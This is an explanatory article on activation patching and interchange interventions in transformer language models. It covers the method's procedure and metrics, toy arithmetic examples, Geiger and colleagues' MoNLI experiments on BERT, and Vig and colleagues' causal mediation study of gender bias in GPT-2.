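# Activation patching and causal tracing in neural language models

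## How swapping an activation tests what a component carries

In activation patching, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, but replaces the value of a single internal part with the value that part took on a different input. The rest of the computation then runs as usual. If the output changes as expected from the new value, the part carried the information being tested and the network used it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by studying its internal values as well as its outputs. Groups around Atticus Geiger and Jesse Vig applied forms of it to language models in 2020. It became much better known through *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which used a version of it to investigate where GPT models store facts.

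An activation is the vector or number that a component of the network computes for a particular input. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input, and patching does not change them.

### The grid inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Meng and colleagues draw this computation as a grid of hidden states, with one cell for each token position at each layer. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still common in patching work, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. The six-token prompt "3+5+2=" therefore fills 72 cells, not counting the embeddings.

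At position $i$, let $a_i^{(l)}$ be the contribution of the attention heads in layer $l$, and $m_i^{(l)}$ the contribution of that layer's MLP. The state after the layer is then

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}$$

The plus signs matter here. A layer adds to the state it receives and does not overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a component in layer 2 can affect one in layer 9 directly.

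Attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted mix of information from the streams at various positions and adds the result to the stream at one of them. Every layer has several heads running in parallel. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of two weight matrices) transforms the information within a single position. In GPT-style models, a head can use information only from its own position and earlier ones, so a change at one position never affects those before it. The prediction comes from the final state at the last position. A matrix turns that state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

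### Why reading an activation is not enough

One way to learn what a cell holds is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to decode many properties from activations. But a good probe establishes only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it.

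*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network small enough to check by hand to show that a probe can succeed on a hidden value that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers $i, j, k$ and computes three hidden values, $i+j$, $i+j+k$, and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the second hidden value and the other two have no effect on it. Given 1, 2, 4, the hidden values are 3, 7 and 4, and the output is 7. A probe on the first hidden value recovers $i+j$ perfectly, so someone relying only on the probe could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result.

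Large trained networks show the same gap. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran controlled synthetic tests in which a probe recovered, with high accuracy, a property that the task did not require. When Geiger and colleagues probed Google's language model BERT for the logical relation between two noun phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly every location they tried, but swaps showed that the information affected the answer at only a few. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where a model had given the wrong answer. In one test condition, a probe on the final layer's residual stream still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

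To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to change that property and see how the network's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erase a property from the activations and check whether the predictions get worse. Patching instead replaces what was there with something specific.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps with a pair of prompts about landmarks:

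1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the first, the source input, and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the second, the base input. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored one. Everything downstream now computes from the new value.
4. Compare the output with what the base input normally gives. Here that means watching the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".

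Researchers usually repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head, every MLP or every cell of the grid to map where a swap has an effect.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the patched run in the notation of causal inference as $f(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{do}(f^c(\mathbf{x}) = \tilde{h}))$. This is the output of model $f$ on base input $\mathbf{x}$ when the experimenter sets component $c$ to $\tilde{h}$. The "do" means that the experimenter imposes the component's value, whereas a probe only observes it.

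Swapping the output of a single attention head replaces one term in the sum that forms the residual stream, but swapping the residual stream itself at one layer and position replaces everything that has accumulated there, including the contributions of all earlier layers. A successful residual-stream swap at layer 8 therefore shows that the information passes through layer 8, though the model may have computed it earlier, for example at layer 3.

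In many experiments, the clean run gives the correct answer and the corrupted run does not, because the researcher has altered its input. The researcher may substitute another landmark or, as Meng and colleagues did, add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. "Correct" means correct for the clean prompt, so "Rome" can count as wrong even when the corrupted prompt asks about the Colosseum. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the original was necessary to keep the answer. The two tests can disagree when components back each other up or work only in combination.

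The effect also needs a number. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". A component that raises the score of every city equally drops out of the subtraction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, then put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

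Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and restoring one head's clean activation raises it to 0.5. The patch recovers 3.5 of the 7-point gap, so the recovery is one half. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Values outside this range are possible but less common.

### A network that adds three numbers

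Arithmetic shows clearly what a swap can reveal, because each hypothesis about what a component carries predicts a specific number. Suppose a network computes $a+b+c$. The base input is 1, 2, 4, which gives 7, and the source input is 5, 3, 1, which gives 9. The experimenter copies one component's activation from the source run into the base run. The network then uses the source value for whatever that component carries and the base values for everything else.

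| What the component carries | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | (5+3)+4 | 12 |
| $a$ only | 5+2+4 | 11 |
| $b$ only | 1+3+4 | 8 |
| $c$ only | 1+2+1 | 4 |
| $b+c$ | 1+(3+1) | 5 |
| $a+c$ | (5+1)+2 | 8 |
| the full sum | 5+3+1 | 9 |
| nothing the network uses | 1+2+4 | 7 |

An output of 12 is good evidence that the component carries $a+b$, since neither input gives 12 without the swap and a network that the swap had merely broken would be unlikely to output 12. An output of 8 is ambiguous, because with this pair of inputs a component that carries $b$ and one that carries $a+c$ would both produce it. The source 5, 9, 1 would separate them, giving 14 for $b$ and 8 for $a+c$. Real experiments therefore use many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is correct.

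In the small network from the discussion of probes, the first hidden value is 3 on the base input and 8 on the source input. Copying the 8 into the base run leaves the output at 7, because the output weight on that value is zero. Copying the second hidden value instead changes the output to 9. The network therefore doesn't use a partial sum, even if a probe finds one.

The network may use the component even if the output stays at 7 after the swap. The component might carry something that both inputs share, such as a signal that the task is addition. Patching is sensitive only to differences between the inputs, so swapping that signal changes nothing, however much the network depends on it. Another component that holds a second copy of the information can also hide an effect.

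Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, which they trained until it could add three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 1 and 10, without error. They searched each layer for a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream that, when swapped, changed the output as if one of the numbers or sums had been swapped. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum at layer 11. In the layers between, the partial sum $a+b$ fitted better than $b+c$ or $a+c$, probably because the model can use the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second. No partial sum fitted every input, so the model did not move through the calculation in distinct stages.

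The full sum, however, fitted perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where no addition had happened. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Once enough of the stream is swapped, the model is more or less processing the source and will give the source's answer, so a 9 is the easiest result in the table to get.

### Why not simply delete the component?

Deletion, or ablation, is an older and simpler experiment in which the experimenter sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and observes how the output changes. In the toy network, zeroing a hidden value of 3 that feeds into the output lowers the output from 7 to 4. This shows that the component contributed 3, but not whether that 3 was $a+b$ or something else with the same value. Even this much is clear only because the toy network represents the number 3 as the value 3. A transformer spreads a number over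 a vector, and the zero vector need not represent zero. Zeroing a component that carries $a+b$ will probably give a wrong answer, but so will zeroing one that carries $a$ or one that carries the signal that the task is addition. The experimenter therefore learns that the component matters, but not what it carries. Deletion is also more likely than swapping to give later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, and these unusual inputs may cause some of the damage.

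The experimenter decides which piece of information to change by choosing the source prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its activations reflect the language, the landmark, and the fact that the prompt is a statement about a location, and deleting activations could disturb any of these. Using the Italian source prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but keeps the landmark, while "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language. If both prompts name the Colosseum but one calls for its city and the other for its country, patching identifies the components that select which attribute to recall.

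*Where's the Plan?* (2026) replaced the activation at the position of the last word in a rhyming prompt with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Google's Gemma-3-27B then produced the other prompt's rhyme in 96% of runs, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 90%. Substituting a vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated prompt almost never produced that rhyme at any layer. Both percentages come from a single pair of prompts with 100 samples, so they are weak evidence of how general the effect is. But the comparison with the other substitutions rules out the possibility that any disturbance at that position would have produced the new rhyme.

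### One operation, several names

The literature has no settled name for this technique. Zhang and Nanda treat activation patching, causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising as names for the same thing. Heimersheim and Nanda add "resample ablation" and advise against "causal tracing", because some authors use it for the version with random noise and others for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines activation patching as patching from a clean run into a corrupted one, which leaves noising without a name. Ferrando and colleagues reasonably avoid calling a swap an "ablation", since it replaces the activation and removes nothing. The base input is called the "destination" in one paper and the "target" in another.

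Some of the names mark real differences. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts, defines an interchange intervention as fixing a variable to the value it would take on another input. The study makes this swap in both a stated algorithm and the network, then checks whether their outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition and shows that patching, causal tracing, mediation analysis and several kinds of ablation all fit within one mathematical theory. It is clearest to use "activation patching" for the swap in either direction, "interchange intervention" when the swap tests an algorithm's prediction, and "causal tracing" for the noise-and-restore experiments of Meng and colleagues. Older papers don't make these distinctions, so it helps to check which run supplied the activation and which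 received it.

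## Geiger and colleagues: from fair inference tests to interchange interventions, 2019 to 2020

The interchange intervention came out of research on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. It first appeared in a 2020 paper, which Geiger and colleagues credited when they extended the method in 2021. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 paper from the same group as an application of causal abstraction, their theory for comparing networks with algorithms, which makes it easy to date the method a year too early. The 2019 paper contains no interventions; the group only trained networks and scored their answers. It did contribute an algorithm to compare networks with, one whose intermediate values have names,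 so that a researcher can ask whether a network computes them too.

### A fair test of inference

When a network fails a hard test, the fault may lie with the network or with training data that lacked the necessary information. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) tried to rule out the data as the cause. They describe a task as a composition tree. The inputs are at the leaves, every other node applies a function to the values directly below it, and the top node gives the answer. A training set is fair if a simple learner can use it to solve the whole task by memorising what each function returns and filling in the tree. It is enough for the training examples to include every combination of inputs that each function can receive.

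Their smallest example uses eight sentences of propositional logic, all of the form $V_1 \Rightarrow U\,V_2$. Each $V$ is true (T) or false (F), and $U$ is either negation (¬) or an operator that does nothing. The arrow means "if … then", which is false only when the left side is true and the right side false. The tree first applies $U$ to $V_2$ and then applies the arrow. Four training sentences are enough:

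- T ⇒ F
- T ⇒ ¬F
- F ⇒ ¬T
- F ⇒ T

Together they give each operator both truth values as input, and they give the arrow all four combinations, because ¬F counts as T and ¬T as F. The other four sentences are therefore a fair test. For example, a learner has never seen T ⇒ ¬T, but it has seen that ¬T is F and that T ⇒ F is false, which are the two steps needed to evaluate it.

The NLI version has quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs, as in "every tall kid happily kicks every rock", and its tree covers more than $10^{26}$ sentence pairs. The three labels are equally common, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. After training on 500,000 examples, four standard architectures scored between 47% and 54% on new examples, while two networks with the shape of the tree built into them reached 80% and 90%. Since the training data was fair, Geiger and colleagues blamed the standard architectures.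 In 2021, the group reused the tree as an algorithm to test BERT against.

Fairness makes a model's failure on a test informative, but it adds much less to what we can conclude from a success. For the same eight logical sentences, a different program could first combine $V_1$ with $U$, then use the result to choose which of three rules to apply to $V_2$: always answer true, copy $V_2$, or flip $V_2$. This program gives the right answer to all eight sentences without computing the truth value of the right-hand side. No choice of test sentences can distinguish it from the original tree, because the two programs agree on every input.

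The 2019 training procedure does not solve this problem. Geiger and colleagues also trained the networks to label pairs of phrases from inside each sentence pair, such as "tall kid" and "tall kid", or "happily kicks" and "kicks". But the standard networks received each phrase pair as a separate input, so a network could label the phrases correctly without computing the same relations when processing the full sentences.

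### MoNLI and the algorithm INFER

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, chose a much simpler inference task and looked inside the network. Their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 examples, in each of which the hypothesis replaces one word of the premise with a more general or more specific one. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments", since they might be playing drums. The label in such cases is "neutral", meaning the hypothesis may or may not be true.

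Negation occurs in 1,202 of the examples. After training on a general NLI dataset, BERT labelled only 2.2% of these correctly, far worse than guessing. This suggests that BERT was mostly ignoring the word "not" and going only by the two substituted words, since a model that always did this would get every negated example wrong.

Further training on MoNLI fixed the problem. Geiger and colleagues split the negated examples into 1,002 for training and 200 for testing, with no substituted words in common. The training words included "instrument" and "tree", while the test words included "dog" and "building". BERT therefore could not have memorised how "dog" behaves under negation, and its success suggests that it had learned a general rule of reversal. This evidence still comes only from BERT's answers and has the same limits as the 2019 results.

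The rule they had in mind is a short algorithm called INFER:

1. Compare the two substituted words and store the result in a variable, *lexrel*. Its value is ⊏ if the premise word is the more specific one (taxi ⊏ car) and ⊐ if it is the more general one (trees ⊐ elms).
2. If the sentences contain a negation, return the opposite of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise return *lexrel*.

A result of ⊏ means "entailment" and ⊐ means "neutral". The question is whether BERT also computes *lexrel* somewhere and uses it to reach its answer.

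### The swap and its two predictions

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already used a probe's error to adjust the internal state of a recurrent language model towards the correct grammatical number, which raised its accuracy on verb agreement from 78.1% to 85.4%. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) subtracted one word's vector from a network's encoding of a command and added another's, so the network produced the actions for "jump around left" instead of "jump opposite left". In both studies the researchers calculated the new state, whereas Geiger, Richardson and Potts took it from the same network's run on another input.

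For a base input $i$, a source input $j$ and a location $L$ in BERT, Geiger and colleagues write BERT's output after the interchange intervention as $\text{BERT}_{L(i)\to L(j)}(i)$. The same experiment on the algorithm runs INFER on $i$ with the value of *lexrel* from $j$, and its result follows directly from the rules:

$$\text{INFER}_{lexrel(i)\to lexrel(j)}(i) = \begin{cases} \text{INFER}(i) & \text{if } lexrel(i) = lexrel(j) \\ \text{the opposite of INFER}(i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

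If BERT stores *lexrel* at $L$ and uses it, the two experiments must agree. They must also agree when the inputs trade roles, so every pair of examples has to satisfy two equalities:

$$\text{BERT}_{L(i)\to L(j)}(i) = \text{INFER}_{lexrel(i)\to lexrel(j)}(i)$$

$$\text{BERT}_{L(j)\to L(i)}(j) = \text{INFER}_{lexrel(j)\to lexrel(i)}(j)$$

For example, let $i$ be the taxi example and let $j$ go from "The children are not climbing trees" to "The children are not climbing elms". Both are labeled entailment, because the taxi example has *lexrel* ⊏ and no negation, while the elm example has *lexrel* ⊐, which the negation turns into ⊏. Swapping *lexrel* makes both neutral. The taxi example now has ⊐ with no negation to reverse it, and the elm example has ⊏, which the negation reverses to ⊐. A location that simply passed on the source's answer would give entailment in both cases and fail this test.

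One pair is not enough, however, because the taxi and elm examples also differ in whether they contain a negation, and swapping that fact instead of *lexrel* would also turn both answers to neutral. The sitar example helps because it has a negation but the same *lexrel* as the taxi example, so under INFER a swap between those two should change neither answer.

| What the location carries | Taxi example with elm vector | Elm example with taxi vector | Taxi example with sitar vector | Sitar example with taxi vector |
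|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lexrel* | neutral | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| whether there is a negation | neutral | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| the final answer | entailment | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| nothing BERT uses | entailment | entailment | entailment | neutral |

Each row is different, so these four swaps can distinguish all four hypotheses.

### Seven million swaps

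Geiger and colleagues considered three positions at each of BERT's 12 layers: the substituted word in the premise, its replacement in the hypothesis, and a special token at the start of the input from which BERT makes its final classification. This gave 36 candidate locations. BERT processes the premise and hypothesis together and, unlike GPT, lets every position draw on the positions both before and after it. Any of the three positions could therefore hold a comparison of the two words.

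Testing every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken too much computing, so Geiger and colleagues tried a random sample of swaps at each location and picked the most promising one, the hypothesis word at layer 3. There they ran a swap for every ordered pair of the 2,678 examples, about 7.2 million in total.

The equalities did not hold across the whole dataset, so Geiger and colleagues looked for subsets where they did. The results can be drawn as a graph in which each example is a point and a line joins two examples if both of their equalities hold. A clique is a set of examples in which every pair is joined, so within a clique BERT responds to every swap exactly as INFER does. A greedy search, which builds a clique step by step without trying every possibility, found cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In the largest, all 9,506 swaps between different examples came out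 as predicted. Larger cliques may exist, since finding the largest one in a graph of this size is probably not feasible.

Could cliques this large arise by chance? Suppose that a line joins each pair of examples with probability one half, independently of all the others. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ examples out of $n$. For those $k$ to form a clique, all $\binom{k}{2}$ pairs among them need a line, which happens with probability $2^{-\binom{k}{2}}$. The expected number of cliques of size $k$ is the product:

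$$E = \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-\binom{k}{2}}$$

The exponent in the preprint's formula is missing its minus sign. This must be a misprint, because without the sign the formula gives more cliques than there are possible sets of examples. For $n = 2{,}678$ and $k = 20$, there are about $10^{50}$ possible sets, but the misprinted formula gives about $10^{107}$ cliques. The corrected formula gives about $9 \times 10^{-8}$. For $k = 21$ it gives about $10^{-11}$, which agrees with Geiger and colleagues' statement that chance would produce fewer than $10^{-8}$ cliques of more than 20 examples. For the smallest clique they report, which has 37 examples, it gives about $10^{-117}$.

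The assumption of one half is also generous. If each of the two equalities held independently with probability one half, a line would appear only a quarter of the time, and large cliques would be even rarer.

### How much the cliques prove

Beating a coin flip is weaker evidence than it appears from these tiny numbers, because a location with no effect on the output would also do so easily. INFER predicts no change whenever two examples have the same *lexrel*, and at such a location the output never changes. If BERT labels the examples correctly, all those with *lexrel* ⊏ would then form one clique, and all those with ⊐ would form another. With 2,678 examples and only two values, at least one of these cliques would have 1,339 members or more. A clique's size alone is therefore no evidence that BERT uses *lexrel*. Geiger and colleagues also observe that each of their four cliques contains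 many pairs for which the swap changed BERT's prediction, which rules out a location with no effect.

The possibility that the location carries the final answer, rather than *lexrel*, is harder to rule out. If two examples both contain a negation, or both lack one, swapping the answer has the same effect as swapping *lexrel*. The cliques are evidence against this possibility only to the extent that they mix examples with and without negation, as the taxi and elm pair does.

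The comparison with probing favours the method more clearly. Geiger and colleagues trained small linear probes at all 36 locations and checked that they did poorly on randomly assigned labels, so that a good score could not come from memorisation. The probes recovered *lexrel* with high accuracy at 34 locations, all except the start token in the first two layers, and recovered BERT's final answer at 32. These results did little to narrow down where BERT might store *lexrel*. At one layer a probe reached 100% accuracy, yet the swaps there turned up no subset of examples that behaved as INFER predicts. Because the search was limited, this is only moderate evidence that no such subset exists.

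The preprint appeared in April 2020, the same month as a study by Jesse Vig's group that used interventions to trace gender bias. In the preprint, Geiger and colleagues claimed that the fine-tuned BERT embeds modular, general theories of lexical entailment. In the version published in November, they claimed only that BERT "at least partially embeds" such a theory, with the matching behaviour confined to subsets of MoNLI. The weaker wording fits the results much better. The largest clique covers 3.7% of the dataset, and all four together cover at most 9%. The 98 examples in the largest clique involve only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific words. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that the clique corresponds to a coherent area of meaning, which is plausible but falls far short of a general theory.

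They also gave reasons why BERT might follow INFER more widely than they could detect. BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs, and they had tested only one location in full. Swapping a whole vector might also be too crude if *lexrel* takes up only part of the vector.

The last of these suspicions proved right. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues studied MoNLI again with a method that swaps chosen directions within a vector and leaves the rest unchanged. They used a BERT model that solved the task perfectly and examined the start token's 768-dimensional vector. At layer 9 they found 256 directions that behaved like *lexrel* and another 256 that behaved like a variable for negation. Every swap in their training data gave the predicted answer. Swapping groups of individual neurons instead gave the predicted answer far less often, even in the best case.

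But the same study also found evidence against the idea that BERT had stored the relation itself. The researchers could split the *lexrel* directions into two parts, one for the identity of each word, and 97% to 98% of swaps still had the predicted result. At that point, BERT apparently represented both words but had not yet compared them. The original test could not distinguish a stored relation from two stored words, because swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them.

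A similar doubt applies to the 2020 cliques, where the swapped vector belonged to the hypothesis word itself and came from an early layer. Suppose the base example goes from "dog" to "animal" and the source from "animal" to "pug". If the vector carries only the word, the swap makes BERT compare "dog" with "pug". The relation flips, just as it would if the vector carried *lexrel*. This won't work for every pair, but it could explain many of the successes among closely related words.

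More recent experiments include checks against some of these alternatives. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested how two current open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, handle negation without any fine-tuning for the task. Given one or more assumptions and a claim, the model had to say whether the claim was true, false or undetermined. For each variable in their algorithm, they designed several kinds of swap, including some that a location carrying only the source's answer would fail. They measured how often each kind of swap gave the predicted answer and reported the lowest rate, so that a high average could not hide a failure. For the variable that records whether the claim is negated, the lowest rate was 88.1% in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini Instruct. For the corresponding variable in the assumption, it was 70.2% and 68.3%.

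## Vig and colleagues: tracing gender bias through neurons and attention heads, 2020

An interchange intervention needs an algorithm that predicts what the swap will do, but a researcher without one can still swap an activation and measure how much the output changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this for gender bias in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They took their measures from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the paths through which it reaches an outcome. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit the study with popularising interventions on individual neurons and attention heads.

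### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

Vig and colleagues borrow an example from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. It is a mediator, a variable on a path from the cause to the outcome.

The total effect is the difference in recovery with and without the drug. Pearl divides it by imagining two treatments. For the natural direct effect, doctors give the drug but hold each patient's aspirin at the amount they would take without it. For the natural indirect effect, doctors withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. The word "natural" distinguishes these from a controlled direct effect, where everyone gets the same fixed dose of aspirin. Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural direct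 effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts.

The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The total effect is recovery. The direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

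These quantities are hard to measure in medicine. The only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment is to treat that patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. Randomising patients into two groups doesn't help, because the same person would have to be observed both with and without treatment. Epidemiologists therefore have to make assumptions about the population.

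A network avoids this obstacle because one run does not affect the next, so a researcher can observe the same sentence both with and without an edit. In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the 2020 conference paper, one reviewer, who later recommended acceptance, objected that Vig and colleagues had not stated the usual assumptions of mediation analysis, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes, and that residual connections might violate them. But researchers need those assumptions to estimate effects they cannot observe. Here the experimenter sets both the input and the mediator and observes the result, and a residual connection is just one more path around the mediator.

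### From "nurse" to "man"

In the language-model version, the patient is a prompt such as "The nurse said that", and the treatment is an edit that replaces "nurse" with "man". The mediator can be a neuron, meaning one number in the vector at the profession word, or an attention head. The outcome is a ratio of two probabilities for the next word:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical} \mid u)}$$

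For the nurse prompt, this is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value below 1 means the prediction is stereotypical, and a model with no preference would score 1.

Vig and colleagues call the edit "set-gender" and the unedited prompt "null". With $z$ for the mediator, the three effects are averages over prompts $u$:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

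$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender},\, z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\, z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

The total effect (TE) takes two forward passes, one on each sentence. The natural direct effect (NDE) also takes two. A run on "nurse" supplies both the baseline ratio and the neuron's value, and a run on "man" has that value inserted. The natural indirect effect (NIE) takes three: one on "man" to get the neuron's value, one on "nurse" to get the baseline, and another on "nurse" with the value from "man" inserted. Four different passes cover all three effects for one neuron. The two unmodified runs can be reused for every other neuron, so each further indirect effect takes one extra pass. Both modified runs are activation patches, with the base and source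 inputs swapped.

In the worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that" the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (Without rounding the ratios first, it comes to 93.8.)

Suppose the prompt still has "nurse", but one neuron at that word takes its value from the "man" sentence. If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21, an invented but plausible figure, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. For the direct effect, the prompt has "man" while the neuron keeps its "nurse" value. If the ratio is then 12.6 instead of 13.1, the direct effect is 12.6/0.14 − 1 = 89.

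These two sum to 89.5, less than 92.6, because the neuron moves the ratio by 0.07 in one sentence and by 0.5 in the other. An indirect effect therefore depends partly on what the rest of the network is doing. It also depends on the definition. In their theory paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect as the change that the neuron makes in the edited sentence. With the same invented numbers, the indirect effect would then be about 3.6 instead of 0.5.

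These numbers are also difficult to interpret as measures of bias. A model with no preference after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12 on this example, because "he" is the correct pronoun for "man". A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore encode the gender of the word "man" and have little to do with a stereotype about nurses.

### Prompts and models

Vig and colleagues ran five sizes of GPT-2, from a compressed version with 82 million parameters to one with about 1.5 billion. For the neuron experiments, they combined 17 templates, such as "The … cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They used only professions that GPT-2 represents as a single token, so the edit changes one position.

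To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues adapted two existing sets of sentences about pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits a reading where "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits one where "she" is the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he". The swap here replaces only a head's attention weights, which determine how much the pronoun draws on each earlier word, with those from the edited sentence. The information the head copies still comes from the unedited sentence.

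The main Winobias results come from a filtered set. Vig and colleagues dropped every example with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. For the smallest model, the average before filtering was 0.012. Filtering makes sense for finding where an effect travels, but the results then describe sentences chosen because they show the effect.

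| GPT-2 version | Total effect, Winobias (filtered) | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| distil | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| small | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| medium | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| large | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights scored about 0.1 on both Winobias and the professions dataset, so the effects come from training. The effects mostly grow with model size on Winobias but show no steady trend on the professions dataset, although the largest model has by far the largest effect there.

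### A few heads and a few neurons

The conference version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, focuses on the finding that a small part of the network accounts for most of the effect. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Vig and colleagues selected heads one at a time, each time adding the one that most increased the joint indirect effect, and found that 10 heads matched the effect of swapping all 144. The first six came from layers 4 and 5.

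Three heads stood out on WinoBias. In the example with the nurse and the farmer, one attends to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, another to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the other candidate. This makes it plausible that the method found heads that help determine whom a pronoun refers to. Ten heads can match the effect of the whole set partly because the other 134 cancel one another out, with many of them reducing the effect.

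Swapping about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of swapping all of them. Some small set was certain to do this, because the count includes the word embeddings, and swapping all 768 embedding values at "nurse" turns the word into "man". Those values make up 7.7% of the total across the embeddings and the 12 layers above them. The experiment found a set about half that size, and 57% of its members came from the embeddings and the first layer. So the result tells us more about how GPT-2 represents the word itself than about where the later layers use gender.

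The extended version of the study also compares swapping neurons together with swapping them separately. Swapping every neuron at once in GPT-2 small gives an effect of 112.3, which by definition is the total effect. Swapping each neuron alone and adding up the effects gives only 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects.

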